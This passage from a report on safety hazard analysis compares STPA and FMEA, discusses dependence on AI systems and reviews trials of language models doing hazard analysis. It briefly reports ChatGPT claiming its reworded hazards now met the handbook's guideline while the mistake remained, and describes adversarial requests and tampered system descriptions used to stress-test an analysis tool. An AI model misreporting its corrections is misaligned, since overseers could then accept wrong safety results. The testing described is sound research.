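In one gradual pathway, the safety constraints are suitable at first but become outdated as the AI's abilities or the threats change. In another, people relax a safeguard too soon because there haven't been any accidents. Suppose that, without the safeguard, accidents would occur at random about once every ten years. The chance of having none in the first two years would be

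$$e^{-2/10} \approx 0.82$$

so two quiet years are weak evidence that the safeguard is unnecessary. A company may still drop it to keep up with competitors, and a government may do so to encourage innovation.

Dependence is a third pathway. People may know that they should restrict an AI system or take it offline, but decide that they can't because the company needs the revenue, an essential service can't run without the system, or managers have staked their reputations on it. Much of this pressure comes from the layers of management and regulation, which Barrett and colleagues leave out of their detailed analysis. A fuller control structure would include those layers, as Tran's did for TikTok.

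Barrett and colleagues, like Rasmussen, warn against fixing only the event that triggers a failure. They recommend regular audits and a formal review of every significant change, and they treat the absence of these checks as itself a warning sign.

Loss of skill like that suggested by the Polish endoscopy study can also make people dependent on an AI system. A hospital whose doctors had lost the ability to calculate doses would find it hard to switch off its prescribing assistant, even if the switch worked. The hospital could test for this dependence by turning the assistant off for a planned morning twice a year, with extra staff on duty. If the doctors couldn't keep up, the hospital would know it could no longer count on the off switch as a safeguard.

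## What tests of the methods show, what they cost and who uses them

A hospital could spend weeks analysing its prescribing assistant, so it would want to know whether the work finds dangers its staff would otherwise miss. This is hard to test because nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards to check the results against. Researchers have instead compared two methods on the same system, or asked whether an analysis would have identified the problems that led to real incidents.

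### FMEA and STPA on the same car system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied FMEA to a system that warns drivers of a likely collision and brakes if they don't react. They compared the results with those of an STPA that Sulaman and others had published in 2014 for the same system. The two methods gave similar results.

This weakens the claim that STPA finds kinds of hazard that FMEA can't. The FMEA may have compared well because it covered both software and hardware, so the analysts considered faulty interfaces and missed deadlines as well as broken parts. An FMEA limited to hardware faults such as worn brake pads and failed sensors might have compared less well.

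The study covers one system, and the comparison is qualitative. Sulaman had also worked on the earlier STPA, and its results could have influenced the FMEA. Even two independent analyses could agree because both had missed the same hazard. STPA has done better in comparisons on other systems, so the result may depend on the system and on who does the analysis.

In an FMEA, detection usually gets a high score when existing checks will probably miss a fault, but on the five-point scale that Sulaman and colleagues describe, a 5 means that the checks will very probably catch it. A fault with a severity of 5 and an occurrence of 2 would then score 50 if the checks nearly always caught it and 10 if they nearly always missed it, so the team would deal with the better-protected fault first. This may be a mistake in the write-up, and it would affect the ranking but not the list of faults.

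Two teams can estimate how much they have both missed by using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the hazards there are, the total is

$$\frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40$$

The teams have found 36 different hazards between them, so about four are missing. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find, but neither is likely. Both teams would probably find the blocked insulin tube and miss the unreported pen injection, so the real number missing is probably higher.

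### Google's pilot

Google began using STPA in 2020, according to slides from SREcon (2025), a conference for engineers who keep large computer services running. Google's main concern in using STPA is outages.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* summarises a pilot that Google published in 2021. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found several defects. If Google had found these defects by doing the analysis at the start, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

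The pilot is good evidence that STPA can find serious problems in a real system with modest effort. But the figure of four incidents depends on the judgement that Google's engineers would have found the defects, recognised that they mattered and fixed them in time, all of which looks easier in hindsight. Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, also co-wrote Google's account, so this wasn't an independent test. And without a second team using another method for the same five months, nobody can say how much of the success was due to STPA and how much to two capable engineers having time to look.

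Google gives an example of the problems its engineers look for. One of its programs monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses and lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than it has. The unsafe control action is lowering a quota below what the service needs. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for one important service that was far too low, so the new quota it calculated was too low as well. Google had added a delay of several weeks so that somebody could step in, but nobody was alerted to the coming change. When the delay ended, the service lost the capacity and a significant outage followed.

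The program handled the figure it received as its designers intended. Engineers had focused on how it calculated quotas and much less on where its information came from. Google reports that this is common in the systems it has analysed. The system was in a hazardous state for weeks before the loss, so there was time to act if anyone had been checking for that state.

Google reports that its analyses have since uncovered hundreds of scenarios, and that each analysis took some engineer-weeks of work. It doesn't report how many of those scenarios would have caused an outage, or what its older methods would have found in the same time.

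Showing that STPA reduces accidents would be harder still. Suppose a company averages four major incidents a year, adopts STPA and has two the next year. If incidents happen independently and the true rate hasn't changed, the chance of having two or fewer in a year is

$$e^{-4}\left(1 + 4 + \frac{4^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.24$$

so a quarter of companies that did nothing would see a fall at least that large. For aircraft or nuclear plants, where serious accidents are much rarer, a single company could wait decades for an answer.

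### Time, training and dependence on the analyst

If "part-time" in Google's pilot meant half of each engineer's hours, the work took about 800 hours. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a much smaller analysis, in which two facilitators and the owner of a training programme on generative AI met for about an hour a week over four months, or roughly 50 hours of work in total. The presenters considered the results accurate but not exhaustive. The analysis covered how a small team selects and delivers training material, a much simpler system than a hospital's prescribing assistant.

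These hours don't include learning the method. Holthaus describes how hard that was at Google in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*. The instructors began with a two-day workshop on drawing control structures. One major difficulty was teaching people how much detail to include. A diagram with every software component is impossible to analyse, but one with too few boxes can hide an important interaction. Perhaps the biggest difficulty was that the seven people in the first class each brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about all seven to give useful advice.

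Google later offered a three-day workshop covering all four steps. Places filled within days, but only about half of those who registered turned up. Most attendees enjoyed it but didn't go on to try STPA on their own systems. Google has since moved towards short recordings with exercises, so that people start their own analysis while they learn. Holthaus still expects an STPA expert to join each project later.

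The need for an expert suggests that results depend heavily on who does the analysis. In one case at Google, the analysts drew a control structure with only four boxes and immediately noticed that one controller lacked feedback it needed for its decisions. A less experienced team might have missed this by drawing 30 boxes or choosing a different four.

AI developers have less experience with these methods than aircraft engineers do. Hong and colleagues review earlier research on the subject, including interviews with practitioners that Rismani and colleagues published in 2023. The research suggests that STPA could be useful for AI products but takes too much time and paperwork for teams that release new versions quickly, and that many developers lack the necessary safety training. Interviews are a good way to find out why people don't use a method, but they can't show whether those people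 would find more hazards with it.

The text-to-image analysis by Rismani and colleagues shows what the method can find when skilled analysts use it, but not what an ordinary product team would find in the week before a release.

### Early trials with ChatGPT

If time and expertise are the main obstacles, a language model that could do the analysis would remove both. Thomas (2024) tested this in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* after hearing that teams were already trying it on safety-critical systems. The test covered only part of step 1. Thomas uploaded the STPA handbook and asked ChatGPT for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite.

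ChatGPT's first hazards were component faults, such as a malfunction in the satellite's temperature control, and not states of the whole satellite as the handbook requires. When Thomas pointed this out, ChatGPT reworded the faults, added that they now followed the guideline and left the underlying mistake in place. After 22 prompts and about two hours, it had produced two acceptable hazards. Human practitioners had earlier identified three for satellites:

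- The satellite exposes people or sensitive equipment to radiation, toxic substances or other dangerous emissions.
- It enters an unstable or unrecoverable orbit.
- It can't collect or return the data its mission requires.

Thomas estimates that a motivated beginner needs 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part of the method and another 10 to 20 to do it. A beginner who gets something wrong tends to reread the handbook and correct related mistakes. ChatGPT corrected only what Thomas pointed out, sometimes failed to apply the correction later, and seemed to reuse phrases from published examples that were outdated or wrong.

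The trial used one system and plain prompts, with no attempt to find better ones. The times for human beginners come from Thomas's teaching experience, not from a group given the same task as ChatGPT. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024. The concern most likely to remain despite these limitations is that the wrong answers looked reasonable, so a team new to STPA might have accepted the first list.

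### SAFARI

In a larger test, reported in *SAFARI* (September 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues gave nine language models cases from real car projects. The benchmark contains 3,000 cases that certified safety engineers had analysed under ISO 26262, with 1,000 set aside for testing. All the cases concern one malfunction, in which the car produces unrequested drive force, but the speed, weather, road and surrounding traffic vary.

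The models first described what could happen and who was at risk. They then rated how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A fixed table in ISO 26262 converts the three ratings into a risk class, which determines how strict the safety requirements must be.

The best model, GPT-5.5, had a macro-F1 score of 0.261 out of 1 on the risk classes. Macro-F1 gives a rare class as much weight as a common one, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one. The model that matched the engineers' class most often did so in 53 per cent of cases, but its macro-F1 was only 0.247. Wu and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules, such as giving the highest severity to any case involving a pedestrian or cyclist. The rules scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

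The most frequent rating error concerned whether people could avoid the harm. In one case, a pedestrian crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down. The engineers rated a collision as usually avoidable by the driver, while the model rated it as very hard to avoid. That one rating moved the case up two risk classes.

Overrating a risk wastes money, but underrating it is more dangerous. When the models answered directly, they put 14.9 per cent of the cases that needed special safety requirements into the class that needs none. This rose to 41.0 per cent when the prompt told them to write out their reasoning first, although a safety engineer might well find the written reasoning reassuring.

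Wu and colleagues' scores only partly support their conclusion that the models are better at describing hazards than at rating them. The models were nearly perfect at naming who was at risk, but the best score for describing how the dangerous event comes about was 0.200 out of 1. Another language model marked these descriptions, and its marks closely matched those of certified engineers on a sample of 180.

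The models often left out details such as a slippery surface or a bend, though some of the marking may have been harsh. In one example, the engineers' answer mentions a downhill road and the model's answer doesn't, but the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope either, so the model may not have been given that detail.

### Applying STPA to the tool itself

Thomas had also drawn a small control structure for the ChatGPT trial, with a human facilitator supervising the model. In one unsafe control action, the facilitator accepts wrong or incomplete results. This could happen because the results arrive too fast to check properly, or because ChatGPT can reproduce the handbook's list of common mistakes, so the facilitator assumes it has avoided them.

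Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, took this idea much further by building a tool that uses language models to do a full STPA, then applying STPA to such tools. The hazards they found include a report released with errors still in it, results from two model versions that nobody can tell apart, and a system description that someone has altered to steer the analysis.

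They turned the resulting constraints into software where they could. For every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, the tool creates a blank that the model must either fill in or mark as not applicable with a reason. Other checks look for vague words such as "adequate" and for standards that aren't on a reference list. The tool won't produce a PDF or send an email until the checks pass or an engineer records a reason for overriding them. However, the model still proposes the controllers, and the tool creates no blanks for any that it leaves out.

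Across an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. A longer list may contain more real hazards, more repetition or both. Tetteh and colleagues did not have safety engineers analyse the same systems, so there is no way to tell which model's lists were better.

They also wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as inventing a source or dropping one of the four types. With no special instructions, the tool's answers averaged 1.03 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest left the average almost unchanged at 1.05. Adding 21 rules specific to hazard analysis raised it to 1.85. The result is useful for anyone writing prompts, but the rules tell the model to do much of what the scoring rewards. The test therefore shows that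 the model follows specific instructions better than general ones, but not whether it finds more hazards.

Tetteh and colleagues could not replicate an early result in which the tool seemed to recognise more of its own hazards as its instructions became more complete. When they repeated the test with fixed settings, the tool mentioned six of eight expected safeguards with no instructions and three with the full set. Further repeats suggested that much of the variation was noise, so one impressive run could mislead anyone judging such a tool.

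| Work | Task | Main result | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Losses and hazards for one satellite | Two hazards after 22 prompts | Component faults listed as hazards; superficial corrections |
| Wu and colleagues | Descriptions and risk ratings for one car malfunction | Best risk-class score of 0.261 out of 1 | Missing context; misjudging whether people could avoid the harm |
| Tetteh and colleagues | Full STPA of three machines and of the tool | 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per machine | Vague constraints; invented standards; large differences between models |

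The tasks are too different to show how much models improved between 2024 and 2026. SAFARI doesn't test STPA, and rating risks is the part of hazard analysis that STPA leaves out. A model that is poor at rating could still be useful for suggesting scenarios to an experienced analyst, who can discard the bad ones.

None of the three tests was designed around a chronic harm. Unwanted drive force causes harm in seconds, and the main risks from the satellite, the brakes and the landing controller are also sudden accidents. Hong and colleagues argue that hazard analysis assisted by a language model can anticipate loss of skill and political polarisation, but the three hazards they followed through to a design for their trail app concern poor personalisation, missing monitoring and users' inability to withdraw consent.

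A fair test would give the model a product such as the companion chatbot, in which every message is acceptable on its own, and check whether its output includes a hazard defined by accumulated exposure. If models rely on published examples, as ChatGPT seemed to in Thomas's trial, they will probably repeat the examples' focus on sudden accidents and miss this kind of hazard.

### Who uses these methods, and what European rules require

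Safety engineers in aerospace, nuclear power and medicine have used STPA for more than ten years, according to SREcon. Developers of the most capable AI models have been slower to adopt comparable methods. As of 2025, their published safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but none described a systematic way of identifying hazards, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. The paper's trial of STPA on a frontier AI system suggests that the method can identify causes that less structured approaches may miss.

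Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. They must also do this before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The article lets companies choose their method but requires them to consider probability as well as severity, so a company that used STPA would have to add probability estimates, which STPA deliberately omits.

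Article 34 can cover chronic harm. The risks it lists include serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being, and it does not limit these to the effects of a single event. The act's introduction also mentions interface designs that may encourage behavioural addiction.

The European Commission has used these rules against products that encourage repeated use. In 2024 it opened a case against TikTok for launching TikTok Lite, which rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risks. TikTok withdrew the rewards from the EU and made a binding commitment not to bring them back. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's main app broke the act through addictive design, including endless scrolling and automatic play. It said TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people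 open the app and how long children spend on it at night. These are measures of exposure, much like those Tran's analysis lacked. The finding isn't a ruling, and TikTok can contest it.

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models. Signatories agree to follow a structured process for identifying systemic risks and to write scenarios of how each could arise, but they can choose their own hazard analysis method.

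They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control and manipulation can both develop gradually. Emotional dependence and loss of skill aren't on the list, so a developer would analyse them only if it decided they were systemic risks. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models only since August 2026, so developers have had little time to learn what it will accept as an adequate search.
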